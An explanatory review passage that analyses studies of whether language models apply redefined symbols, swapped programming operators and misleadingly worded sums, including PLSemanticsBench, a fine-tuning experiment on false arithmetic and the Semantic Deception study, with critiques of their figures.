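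One prompt defines AB as A + B and asks the model to simplify AB + A'B. With the usual meanings, the expression is true when B is true and A is either true or false, so it simplifies to B. The new definition turns AB into A + B and, if it covers every pair of terms written side by side, A'B into A' + B. The whole expression becomes:

```
(A + B) + (A' + B) = A + A' + B = 1
```

The expression always equals 1 because either A or A' must be true. A very literal reader might apply the definition only to the letters AB and still read A'B as "not A, and B", which would simplify the expression to A + B. The three answers differ as follows.

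| A | B | Usual meaning: B | New meaning for every pair: 1 | New meaning for AB only: A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both answered B, which is wrong on either reading of the definition. This is a clear case of interference, since B is the answer that the usual meaning gives. Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote the expression with the new meaning.

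Claude failed on a prompt that defined a NAND gate as outputting 1 only when both inputs are 1, which describes an AND gate. An ordinary NAND gate outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. Claude rejected the prompt's definition and used the standard NAND table, while ChatGPT accepted the new definition. Thota and colleagues counted Claude's response as wrong because the test requires models to follow the prompt's definition.

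The paper draws stronger conclusions than its tables support. It states that all three models were least accurate on redefinition prompts, but ChatGPT did worst on ambiguous hardware terms, and the other two models did just as badly on prompts with missing information as on redefinition prompts. The paper also calls reverting to the usual meaning the most common error across all models, although another error was just as common for ChatGPT and Gemini.

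Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports an overall accuracy of 90 percent, or 27 of 30, for both Claude and ChatGPT, but the family results add up to 28 for each. The breakdown by type of error covers only a third of Claude's errors and two thirds of ChatGPT's. Gemini's overall score corresponds to 6 failures, but the paper's list of failures marks 8 of its responses as incorrect. These inconsistencies don't affect the AB item, because the paper describes those responses directly, but they are another reason not to rely on the percentages.

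### When declining is reasonable

One objection to all of these tests, illustrated by Claude's response to the NAND prompt, is that an odd definition may be the user's mistake, which a good assistant should point out. A student who writes that a NAND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1 has probably confused it with AND. The prompt presents the definition as a fact about NAND gates, so correcting it is sensible.

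The researchers marked this behavior correct on another of the benchmark's prompts, which asks the model to assume that A + A' = 0 and simplify. Claude and ChatGPT rejected the premise because A + A' normally equals 1. But the premise would be true if "+" meant "and", so a model could also have read it as a redefinition. Models therefore have to guess whether to accept or reject such statements.

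Other prompts make it clearer that the new definition is intended. An instruction to redefine π as 462, followed by a question about the first digit of π, can hardly be a mistake. The same is true of the AB item, which introduces its definition as a custom operator. Most of the unit questions are also fairly clear, because the length of a minute is a convention and the question usually mentions the unit or a related one.

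The hardest constant questions are the most open to interpretation. When the prompt sets π to −10 and asks for the Earth's surface area, the study's method requires an answer of about −1.6 billion square kilometres, while the real area is about 510 million. Redefining a symbol does not change the size of the planet, and the question never mentions π, so the standard answer is reasonable. The invented circle question has the same weakness, and asking for the value of πr² when r is 3 would make it a better test.

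The evidence for the claim about model size comes mainly from the hardest questions, where the cause of an error can be ambiguous. A larger model may return the Earth's true surface area because the old value of π interferes, or because it treats the question as one about the real Earth. The first-digit questions are better evidence of interference because they concern the symbol itself, and several models still gave its old value when π was redefined as another constant.

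Stringli and colleagues also counted how often models declined to answer, as a share of the replies that were neither correct nor standard. With free-form answers and no solved examples, the share averaged 56 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, 39 percent for the 70B model and 1 percent for the 405B model. They concluded that larger models decline less often, but the Mistral family does not fit this pattern, with shares of 7 percent for Mistral 7B, 18 percent for Mixtral 8x7B and 16 percent for Mistral Large. Claude 3 Opus and the two newer Sonnet models never declined.

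Solved examples with redefined constants cut the three Llama models' refusal rates to 2 percent or less. This suggests that many refusals occurred because the request was unclear, and that the examples clarified it. A refusal after a one-line redefinition without examples is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot use the new value.

Declining openly is also less harmful than silently using the old meaning. A user who reads that NAND normally works differently can confirm the new definition and ask again, but one who receives B as the answer to the AB question may never notice that the model didn't apply the new definition. A test that counts both responses as failures doesn't record this difference.

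### Training a contrary rule into a model

Models might fail these tests because they cannot apply a rule that contradicts what they know, or because a prompt is not enough to make them apply it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence on this in *Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models by Misleading Them*. They fine-tuned models (trained them further) on false arithmetic such as 4 + 6 = 12, a method they call misleading fine-tuning, or MisFT.

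In the main addition experiment, every false sum was too large by a fixed amount of 3, 5 or 7, and subtraction changed to match. For example, 4 + 6 equals 13 when the amount is 3. The researchers trained five models on 3,600 examples each, some in symbols and some in words such as "plus", but none in the form of story problems. They then tested the models on story problems, such as how many cows a farmer with 4 has after buying 6 more. They told the models to answer directly so that they could not first write out an equation like those in their training.

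| Model | New equations (percent following the false rule) | Story problems (percent following the false rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.3 | 92.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 95.7 | 89.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 92.0 | 86.5 |
| Phi-3-4B | 88.8 | 80.2 |

All five models applied the false rule to a kind of problem missing from this training. The paper reports similar success for multiplication and division, but its story-problem scores for those operations are identical to the addition and subtraction scores for new equations, including the margins of error. This is probably a copying mistake, so the addition results are safer to use.

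When the false rule for a + b was the harder a² + b, Llama-3.1-8B followed it on 94 percent of new equations and 74 percent of story problems. Llama-3.2-3B followed it on 79 percent of equations but only 17 percent of story problems. Inability therefore partly explains the failures when a small model is given a complicated rule.

A model that learns a rule for equations also may not apply it elsewhere. In one experiment, researchers trained only some of the successive layers through which Phi-3-4B processes text and froze the rest. With the last 27 layers frozen, the model followed the false rule on 91 percent of equations but only 7.5 percent of story problems. With the first 27 frozen instead, it followed the rule on 77 percent of equations and 65 percent of story problems.

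Chen and colleagues also swapped the logical symbols for "and" and "or", and those for "all" and "some", in the formulas used for training. They tested the models on arguments in ordinary English with the same words swapped. Llama-3.1-8B gave the answer that fitted the swapped meanings 69 percent of the time, and Llama-3.2-3B did so 63 percent. However, the correct answers were the same as for the original arguments, so a model that ignored words like "all" and "some" could also have scored well. This makes the result weaker evidence than the arithmetic results.

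The researchers also tried to teach the false arithmetic through the prompt alone. They gave the two Llama models 12 examples and asked them to refer to these when answering. Both models scored zero on both equations and story problems. After fine-tuning, the same models followed the false rule on 99.8 and 92.1 percent of story problems, so a basic inability to calculate this way doesn't explain their failure with the prompt.

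The comparison is uneven, though. Fine-tuning used 300 times as many examples as the prompt, which contained only 12, labeled "examples of mathematical operations", with no statement that addition had a new meaning. Chen and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether a good model should follow such examples or reject them as mistakes. A prompt that defined "+" as "add the numbers, then add 3" would have been a fairer test.

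Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the model can replace its old rule for addition with the new one. But with a local definition, the model has to use the new rule for one task while keeping ordinary addition for everything else.

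## Programs run with their operators swapped

Programmers sometimes give a familiar operator a new meaning, which Python, C++ and several other languages allow. For example, a Python program can define a kind of object for which adding 3 to 10 gives 7.

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can follow such definitions. Its benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, puts the complete rules of a small programming language in the prompt and asks the model to run programs by those rules. The researchers then changed what the operators meant. Unlike the tests with π and logic gates, this test has a neutral version as well as a misleading one, so its results can separate familiarity loss from conflict loss.

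### A small language with its rules in the prompt

The language, C⋆, is a cut-down form of C. It has whole-number variables, arithmetic, comparisons, `if`–`else` branches and `while` loops, but no functions or arrays. Its rules state exactly what each part of a program does, and the researchers wrote them in two formats. Small-step rules break a computation into its smallest steps, so addition takes three rules, one for working out the left side, one for the right side and one for adding the results. In the K format, named after a software framework for defining programming languages, addition takes only one rule. The whole language takes 78 small-step rules or 36 K rules.

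Slightly simplified, the rules for adding two numbers look like this:

```
Small-step:    v3 = v1 + v2
               ------------
               v1 + v2 → v3

K:             I1 + I2 => I1 +Int I2
```

In the small-step rule, the condition is above the bar and the result is below it. If v3 is the sum of v1 and v2, the program text `v1 + v2` becomes v3. The K rule replaces `I1 + I2` with the result of ordinary integer addition, written `+Int` in K.

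The prompt instructed the model to act as an interpreter (software that runs programs), use only the supplied rules and assume they were correct. A model therefore had little reason to treat a strange rule as the user's mistake. But the prompt included no warning that any operator had changed, and the plain-language summary of *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* describes the rules as "secretly" rewritten. A model could discover the change only from the rules and one short solved example.

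The programs came from three sources.

| Program set | Programs | Median lines | Median steps when run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 162 | 19 | 20 | C++ solutions to coding problems, adapted by hand |
| Model-translated | 165 | 106 | 180 | C++ contest solutions, translated by Qwen2.5-Instruct 32B |
| Machine-generated | 165 | 794 | 190 | A fuzzer, software that builds random valid programs |

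The researchers replaced meaningful variable names in the human-written programs with random ones, so that the names could not reveal what a program was for. Much of the code in the machine-generated programs never executes, so they take about as many steps to run as the translated programs. But their structure is far more complex, typically with loops nested six deep.

Models had three tasks. In final-state prediction, they gave the value of every variable at the end of the program. In rule selection, they listed, in order, the rules needed to run a single statement. In trace prediction, they listed every rule used in the whole program, with the value of every variable after each rule. An answer with any wrong value or rule was counted as wrong.

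Four of the eleven models do not produce a long chain of thought by default: GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3 70B and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The other seven are reasoning models: o3-mini, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, QwQ 32B and three Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained to reason at length. All eleven are at least a generation behind the strongest models of December 2026.

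### Swapped operators and rare symbols

The misleading version, KeywordSwap, swaps the meanings of operators in pairs: plus with minus, times with divide, less-than with greater-than, equal with not-equal, and "and" with "or". Despite its name, it doesn't change keywords such as `if`, `while` and `break`, nor does it change the assignment sign `=`, the remainder operator `%` or the sign for "not". It tests misleading symbols rather than misleading words, which other researchers have studied using sums encoded in everyday vocabulary.

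The neutral version, KeywordObf, keeps the usual operations but replaces all the operators and keywords, including `while`, with characters from the Caucasian Albanian script, an ancient alphabet that rarely appears in text.

This invented program shows what a swap can do:

```
int x; int y;
x = 9; y = 3;
x = (x + y);
if (x > 7) { x = (x * y); } else { };
```

With ordinary rules, x becomes 12, which is greater than 7, so the program multiplies it by 3 and ends with 36. With the swapped rules, `+` subtracts, so x becomes 6. `>` now means "less than", so `x > 7` is true, and `*` divides 6 by 3 to give 2. A model may also apply only some of the swaps.

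| Operators read with their usual meaning | x after the third line | Test | Final x |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 < 7, true | 2 (correct) |
| Plus | 12 | 12 < 7, false | 12 |
| Greater-than | 6 | 6 > 7, false | 6 |
| Times | 6 | 6 < 7, true | 18 |
| All three | 12 | 12 > 7, true | 36 |

An answer of 36 suggests that the model ignored the swap entirely, and 18 suggests that it misread only `*`. An answer of 12 is less informative because the multiplication line never ran. It shows that the model added, but not how it would have read `*`.

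The 2026 paper is not entirely clear about whether the researchers changed the programs along with the rules. It states at one point that the programs stay the same, but its diagram of the method shows transformed programs, and an earlier version of the study, *PLSemanticsBench* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), describes rewriting both. If the researchers did change both, the program above would contain `x - y`, `x < 7` and `x / y`. The correct answer would be 36, and a model that used the usual meanings would get 2.

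The model has to override the same meanings whether only the rules change or the program is rewritten too, but the amount of work can differ. One human-written program adds up the even numbers from 3 to 8 in a loop that runs while `i <= r`. If only the rules changed, the condition would mean "3 is at least 8", which is false, so the loop would never run. Rewriting the program as well keeps the number of steps the same, which makes the comparison fairer. Most of the descriptions suggest that the program was rewritten.

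The prompt includes a solved example in which a program adds 10 and 23 to get 33, and the template leaves a blank for the addition symbol. When the operators were swapped, the models apparently saw `a - b` with the answer 33, which demonstrates the new meaning of one operator.

### Final states of short programs

The table gives the percentage of human-written programs for which each reasoning model got every variable right.

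| Model | K: standard | K: swapped | K: rare symbols | Small-step: standard | Small-step: swapped | Small-step: rare symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | 81 | 2 | 40 | 58 | 2 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 93 | 21 | 72 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 70B | 88 | 2 | 58 | 89 | 2 | 59 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 71 | 82 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
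| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 | 99 | 98 | 100 |

With K rules, o3-mini lost 16 points when rare symbols replaced the usual ones, and another 43 when familiar symbols had swapped meanings. GPT-5-mini lost 5 points and another 15 under the same changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled all the versions well and did slightly better with swapped operators than with rare symbols under K rules. DeepSeek-Llama 70B got 88 or 89 percent of programs right with ordinary rules and only 2 percent with swapped ones.

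These gaps are too large to be explained by chance variation. Across three runs of each reasoning model, the standard deviation of the score was at most 5.2 points and usually below 2. The paper's abstract reports drops of 40 to 60 points, but some were much larger. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, for example, lost 92 points with small-step rules.

The gap between the rare and swapped versions may understate the conflict loss, because the rare version also replaces `while`, `if` and `=`, which keep their familiar meanings under the swap. A neutral version that replaced only the twelve swapped operators would probably have been easier, and the gap would have been larger.

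Under the swap, QwQ 32B scored 71 percent with K rules and 7 percent with small-step rules. The difference in notation may explain this gap. In K, the swapped rule for addition would be `I1 - I2 => I1 +Int I2`, where `+Int` is visibly different from the program's own `+`. The small-step rule would have an ordinary `+` above the bar and a `-` below it, so the same symbol would have one meaning in the rules and the opposite meaning in the program. But o3-mini scored higher under the swap with small-step rules (63 percent) than with K rules (41 percent), so this explanation cannot hold for every model.

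A model can score high with ordinary rules in the prompt without using them, since GPT-5-mini scored 100 percent on the same programs with no rules. Adding ordinary K rules raised DeepSeek-Qwen 14B from 65 to 81 percent, but lowered Qwen2.5-Instruct 32B from 50 to 29 percent when it answered without a chain of thought. The rules only restated what the operators usually mean, so the longer prompt may have caused that drop. The standard, swapped and rare versions all include a full set of rules, so the effect of adding rules cannot explain the differences between them.

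### Longer and more tangled programs

Thimmaiah and colleagues ran the two harder program sets on three models. These are the results with K rules, in percent.

| Model | Program set | Standard | Swapped | Rare symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | Model-translated | 83 | 31 | 61 |
| QwQ 32B | Machine-generated | 16 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5-mini | Model-translated | 96 | 76 | 86 |
| GPT-5-mini | Machine-generated | 51 | 14 | 23 |
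| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model-translated | 94 | 85 | 91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Machine-generated | 69 | 26 | 49 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had no conflict loss on the short programs, but lost 6 points on the translated ones and 23 on the machine-generated ones. The loss probably grew because errors compound over more operations. The median machine-generated program assigns a value to a variable 86 times when it runs, compared with 9 times for the median human-written one, and each assignment can involve several operators. Gemini still got 53 percent of the variables right in the swapped machine-generated programs, twice the percentage of programs in which it got every variable right.

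With small-step rules, Gemini scored 69, 39 and 47 percent on the same set, a conflict loss of only 8 points. The size of this loss on long programs therefore depends on how the prompt states the rules.

GPT-5-mini's conflict loss with K rules, by contrast, shrank from 15 points on human-written programs to 9 on machine-generated ones, while its familiarity loss grew from 5 points to 28. As with the small models in the flipped-label tests, the smaller conflict loss reflects low accuracy in the neutral version, which was 23 percent here.

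### Chain of thought

The researchers also asked the four models without built-in reasoning to explain their work step by step before answering. The table shows these models' accuracy on human-written programs with K rules.

| Model | Prompt | Standard | Swapped | Rare symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct 14B | Answer only | 27 | 6 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct 14B | Chain of thought | 70 | 2 | 48 |
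| Qwen2.5-Instruct 32B | Answer only | 29 | 4 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct 32B | Chain of thought | 77 | 8 | 56 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Answer only | 29 | 4 | 12 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Chain of thought | 75 | 3 | 56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Answer only | 26 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Chain of thought | 78 | 2 | 38 |

With ordinary rules, a chain of thought raised accuracy by 43 to 52 points, because it lets a model write down each intermediate value and continue from there. A model that answers at once has to produce the final values without recording anything on the way, which is very hard if the program contains a loop.

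Writing out the steps helps a model calculate accurately, but it does not correct the meaning the model gives an operator. On the invented program, a model might write that 9 + 3 is 12, that 12 is greater than 7, and that 12 times 3 is 36. Each step is correct by the usual meanings and follows from the one before, so the model finds no contradiction that might make it recheck the rules.

The scores with swapped operators fit this explanation. Across both rule formats, chain of thought lowered accuracy in seven of eight comparisons, though only by one to four points. A model that makes random slips will sometimes reach the right answer by luck, while one that carefully runs the program with the usual meanings will be right only where the old and new meanings give the same result.

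With rare symbols, a chain of thought raised accuracy by 30 to 44 points, so the same models could apply supplied definitions over many steps when the symbols did not already suggest something else. As a result, the conflict loss grew from 2–8 points with direct answers to 36–53 points with a chain of thought. Much of the interference did not show up in direct answers, because the models could not run any version of the programs that way.

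Training a model to reason at length did not reliably solve the problem either. The DeepSeek models all write long chains of thought, yet two of them scored 2 percent in both formats when the operators were swapped. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are also reasoning models, did much better, but their developers have not published enough about their training to explain the difference.

### Reading the rules

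Thimmaiah and colleagues tested whether the models failed because they could not read formal rules. They gave the models multiple-choice questions that involved matching a rule to its plain English description, or a description to its rule. Each task and version had 200 questions, each with five options taken mostly from closely related rules. Most models scored close to 100 percent in every version, including the swapped one. The exceptions were Qwen2.5-Instruct 14B and GPT-4o-mini, which scored only 80 to 90 percent when choosing small-step rules to fit descriptions.

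These questions cover one rule at a time, so a good score does not prove that a model can find the right rule among 78 in the middle of a program. The results with rare symbols are better evidence that it can. QwQ 32B ran 86 percent of the human-written programs with small-step rules and rare symbols, which it could hardly have done without using the rules. In the same format but with swapped operators, it ran 7 percent.

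A model could fail under the swap in two ways. It could process the new definition of `+` but later revert to the usual meaning, or it could ignore the definition from the start because `+` is already familiar. A rare symbol forces the model to use the definition. The benchmark cannot distinguish these failures, but the second may be common because the prompt contains no warning. Testing a version that announced the swap in plain words would show how much of the loss remains with a warning.

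Rare symbols also take more tokens, which lengthened the median human-written program from 81 tokens to 142. To test whether the extra length hurt accuracy, the researchers replaced the Caucasian Albanian characters with symbols that are each a single token for GPT-4o-mini. With direct answers, the model's accuracy fell from 8.4 to 7.0 percent under small-step rules and from 8.2 to 6.2 percent under K rules. With a chain of thought, it fell by one to three points.

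This test used only one fairly weak model and the shortest programs. Its figures also disagree with the main results. With a chain of thought and the original rare symbols, GPT-4o-mini scores 18.1 percent with K rules here but 38 percent in the main table. The paper does not explain the difference. In any case, extra tokens would not undermine the main finding, because they make the neutral version harder, and removing them should widen its lead over the swapped version.

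### Single rules and full traces

Swapping the operators hurt performance much less when models only had to select the rules for one statement. The table compares the two tasks for three models with small-step rules.

| Model | Task | Standard | Swapped | Rare symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | Final state | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| QwQ 32B | Rule selection | 49 | 44 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | Final state | 95 | 3 | 77 |
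| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | Rule selection | 47 | 38 | 38 |
| GPT-5-mini | Final state | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| GPT-5-mini | Rule selection | 80 | 81 | 81 |

In this format, swapping the operators changed the models' scores by anywhere from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 7. The losses were larger with K rules, but rare symbols usually caused a similar loss there. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, for example, scored 79 percent with standard K rules, 66 with swapped operators and 65 with rare symbols. This is a loss from unfamiliar notation, with no added loss from conflict with the operators' usual meanings. The main exception was o3-mini, which scored 93 percent with standard rules, 65 with swapped operators and 84 with rare symbols.

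The small-step results do not support Thimmaiah and colleagues' conclusion that most models fail under the swap even on this task because they rely on the symbols' learned meanings. A simpler reading is that rule selection seldom requires the model to use an operator's meaning. To choose the rule for `x - y`, a model can search the prompt for the rule that contains a minus sign and copy its number, whether that rule adds or subtracts. The meaning does matter for comparisons, since true and false results have different rules, but much of the task is matching symbols. The small losses show that models can locate the redefined rule, but not that they will apply it when they have to calculate.

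Trace prediction was so difficult that the results reveal little about the effect of the swap. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 32 percent of full traces correct under standard small-step rules and 35 percent with either swapped operators or rare symbols. With K rules, o3-mini fell from 19 percent to 3 percent with swapped operators and to 13 percent with rare symbols. Most other models scored at or near zero even with standard rules. The 2026 paper reports that only four models scored above zero, but the 2025 version also lists low scores for a few others, including 8 percent for DeepSeek-Qwen 32B.

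### Whether the wrong answers follow the old meanings

Low scores under the swap do not by themselves prove interference. The clearest test would be to run every swapped program with the operators' usual meanings and count how often a model's wrong answer matched the result. The 2026 paper gives no such count, although the researchers had the software to make one. In the 2025 version, Thimmaiah and colleagues report that they inspected failures by hand and that the main cause was models not using the new meanings of well-known operators, but they do not say how many failures they inspected.

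The average share of a program's variables that each model got right offers some indirect evidence. The tests with small-step rules covered twelve cases: QwQ 32B, the three DeepSeek models, and four other models, each run with and without a chain of thought. The shares ranged from 60 to 100 percent under standard rules, from 41 to 92 percent with rare symbols, and from 20 to 38 percent with swapped operators. QwQ 32B got nearly every variable right under standard rules but only 38 percent under the swap, the same as GPT-4o-mini.

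The models would produce these results if they all ran the programs with the operators' usual meanings. They would correctly compute the variables that don't depend on a swapped operator, such as a constant that the program sets once, and miss most of the rest, however good they were at running programs. Random confusion could also leave only the easiest variables correct, but it would not readily explain why strong models fell to the same level as weak ones, or why a chain of thought helped so much with rare symbols and not at all with swapped operators. Given these results and the manual inspection, the old meanings are the most likely cause of most failures.

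### Predicting errors instead of results

In their follow-up study, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do better when the answer is short. They gave models the same language and rules, but asked only whether a program would run without an error and, if not, which rule it would break. They call this task Program Executability Prediction (PrEx).

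The study used 491 valid programs from PLSemanticsBench and five faulty copies of each, for a total of 2,946. Each copy had one error: a `break` outside a loop, a `continue` outside a loop, a division by zero, a modulo by zero, or an undeclared variable. The study tested open models from the Qwen2.5-Coder, DeepSeek and Ministral 3 families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows some results for human-written programs with K rules.

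| Model | Prompt | Standard | Swapped | Rare symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | Built-in reasoning | 99 | 77 | 98 |
| Ministral 3 14B | Chain of thought | 99 | 79 | 91 |
| Ministral 3 14B | Answer only | 90 | 75 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Chain of thought | 99 | 81 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Answer only | 70 | 57 | 39 |

On the human-written programs, rare symbols did more harm than swapped operators, the reverse of the pattern in PLSemanticsBench. The median loss was 32 points with rare symbols and 19 with swapped operators. Extra tokens cannot be the reason, because Marinov and colleagues used symbols that take one token each, such as a star for addition. But some of these symbols are not fully neutral. The dollar sign, which stands for multiplication, already has other uses in programming.

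The choice of errors probably explains most of the reversal. To recognize a misplaced `break` or `continue`, a model must know which symbols stand for `break`, `continue` and `while`. The rare version replaces these keywords, but the swap does not. Marinov and colleagues found that rare symbols made these two errors harder to identify than the others. The swap also doesn't change the meaning of the remainder operator `%`, and an undeclared variable involves no operator.

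That leaves division by zero as the only error that depends directly on a swapped operator. In the study's example, the faulty line divides 3045 by 0. After the swap, the line would be `3045 * 0`. A model that uses the old meaning would treat this as multiplication, which causes no error.

Division-by-zero programs make up one sixth of the test, so a model that missed all of them and got everything else right would score about 83 percent. No model scored above 81 percent under the swap on the human-written programs. Marinov and colleagues also report that accuracy on division-by-zero errors fell under the swap. A median loss of 19 points may therefore include an almost complete failure on the one kind of error that the swap affects directly. For the same reason, the difference between the swapped and rare versions of PrEx is not a good measure of conflict loss.

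This also explains why a chain of thought could raise scores under the swap in PrEx, from 57 to 81 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. It helped with errors unrelated to the swapped operators.

The swap hurt performance more on the machine-generated programs, where a model may have to follow more arithmetic before reaching the error. With K rules, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B fell from 89 percent to 58 percent under the swap, and to 68 percent with rare symbols. Scoring was strict, so some of these failures may be minor. On one short program, the same model correctly identified a remainder after division by zero but cited rule 24 instead of rule 23, so its answer was marked wrong.

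Neither study tested a model released in late 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran at least 97 percent of the short swapped programs correctly, so newer models may also do well on them. The machine-generated programs would be a harder test, since Gemini ran only 26 percent of them correctly with swapped K rules.

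## Sums and procedures written in misleading everyday words

Everyday words can create a conflict beyond the one between a swapped operator's old and new meanings, because several of them together can form a different request. *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would still do additions written to read as ordinary questions.

### A sum that reads as a question

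Each of their prompts has a table that assigns a new symbol to every digit, the plus sign and the equals sign. It also has an instruction to perform a calculation, followed by the calculation in the new symbols. One calculation reads "what is the capital of France , answer in one word", which decodes as follows.

| Symbol | what | is | the | capital | of | France | , | answer | in | one | word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
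| Meaning | 3 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 5 | + | 6 | 0 | 7 | 1 | = |

The comma also stands for a digit, so the sum is 34825 + 6071 = 40896. A model could also give the answer in the new symbols, as "is answer the studio ,", where "studio" stands for 9. A model that replies "Paris" has responded to the ordinary meaning of the words instead of doing the sum.

The conflict comes from the sentence as a whole. The individual words do not conflict with their new meanings the way a plus sign conflicts with subtraction. "Capital" has no usual number, and "one" even stands for 1.

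### From letter strings to a request

De Leeuw and colleagues used the same five sums throughout, with three- to five-digit numbers, and changed only the symbols. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each level.

| Symbols | Example | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek v3 | DeepSeek r1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Letter strings | ahxa rcxxy rnc d fnx uwnr zygi ukavy | 94 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
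| 2: Random words | work sum feast competence knock evolution find hunting | 90 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| 3: A statement | she always brings coffee when visiting her friends | 82 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| 4a: A request for a longer text | explain to me the Pythagorean theorem in a stepwise manner | 60 | 100 | 94 | 60 |
| 4b: A question with a one-word answer | what is the capital of France , answer in one word | 40 | 94 | 88 | 40 |

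All four models are now several generations old. The study had no version with ordinary digits, so it can't measure familiarity loss. Level 2 is the best neutral comparison for the questions, because both use real words. The conflict loss from level 2 to level 4b is 50 points for GPT-4o and r1, 12 for v3 and 6 for o1.

The random words were not always neutral, though. In the example above, which encodes 854 + 936, "sum" stands for 5 and "competence" stands for plus. A misleading word like "sum" could have lowered the level 2 scores slightly and made the conflict loss look smaller than it was.

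### Answering the question or getting the sum wrong

A model can fail by answering the sentence instead of doing the sum, or by getting the sum wrong. De Leeuw and colleagues recorded these failures separately, along with a third group of confused replies, such as those that broke off without an answer. The next table shows the 50 replies from each model at level 4b.

| Model | Right sum | Wrong sum | Confused | Answered the sentence |
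|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| o1 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 44 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek r1 | 20 | 17 | 8 | 5 |

Wrong sums account for 50 of the 69 failures, while striking replies like "Paris" account for only 8. GPT-4o attempted the calculation every time at every level, but got most of the sums wrong at the last level.

A wrong sum can come from misreading the symbols or from adding incorrectly, and the paper does not separate these errors. The researchers also tried a few sentences on OpenAI's o3 through the ChatGPT website, and one reply suggests misreading. On the France question, o3 answered 9496, which is 3425 + 6071 and leaves out the 8. The word for 8 was "the", so o3 probably skipped it as a small word that hardly matters to the question. A summary of its reasoning also mentioned Paris. However, this is a single reply, and a model could drop a letter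 string in the same way.

### Whether chain of thought makes it worse

De Leeuw and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought may increase the interference, because a model that repeats the misleading words as it reasons may give them more weight. They note that only the two reasoning models, o1 and r1, ever answered the sentence, and that r1 was less accurate than v3.

Their table has at least as much evidence against this idea. No model beat o1 at any level. v3 came second, and although it is not a reasoning model, the researchers mention that it also writes out its steps. GPT-4o, which they chose as the model without a chain of thought, did as badly as r1 at the last level. The four models also differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. A better test would give one model the same prompts with and without a chain of thought. The study of swapped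 operators did this, and writing out the steps helped greatly with rare symbols but not with swapped ones.

The paper also concludes that language models have no genuine capacity to reason. But o1 decoded and solved 247 of the 250 sums, which is hard to reconcile with such a general claim, however one defines "genuine".

### Five sums and a rival instruction

The phrase "answer in one word" is itself an instruction, so a model might decode the sum correctly but still obey the phrase and answer without written working. This would make a five-digit addition harder, especially for a model without hidden reasoning, such as GPT-4o. De Leeuw and colleagues acknowledge that the phrase could strongly affect the results and may test something other than how models handle symbols. The phrase cannot explain the whole decline, because GPT-4o had already fallen from 82 to 60 percent on requests for longer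 texts.

The experiment is also small. Each level has only five sentences, and ten replies to the same prompt are not ten independent tests. One sentence that a model always gets wrong lowers its score for that level by 20 points. The paper reports that GPT-4o's drop from level 3 to level 4a would have a probability of about 0.0005 if the level made no difference. An ordinary test on two separate groups of 50 replies gives about 0.015, which is above the paper's threshold of 0.005. GPT-4o's full decline, from 94 to 40 percent, is too large to be chance variation between replies, but much of it could still be due to the particular sentences used.

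GPT-4o and r1 both scored 90, 82, 60 and 40 percent at four of the five levels. If the two models were equally accurate and every reply were independent, the probability of four exact matches would be about 1 in 10,000. Repeated prompts make matches somewhat more likely, but a copying error is a real possibility. The paper does not comment on these matches. It contains at least one error of this kind: a table of statistical tests lists GPT-4o and v3 as having the same results on random words, although they scored 90 and 100 percent. The r1 and GPT-4o figures therefore need checking against the original replies before anyone relies on them.

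### Plain-English procedures with renamed commands

Testing the worked example with SORT, BLICK and REVERSE would require an experiment that defines an invented procedure in plain English and changes only its command words. No published study appears to have done exactly this with fitting, neutral and misleading words. The closest uses Blocksworld, a well-known puzzle in which a hand that can hold one block at a time rearranges stacks of blocks. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put one down, stack one on another, or unstack it.

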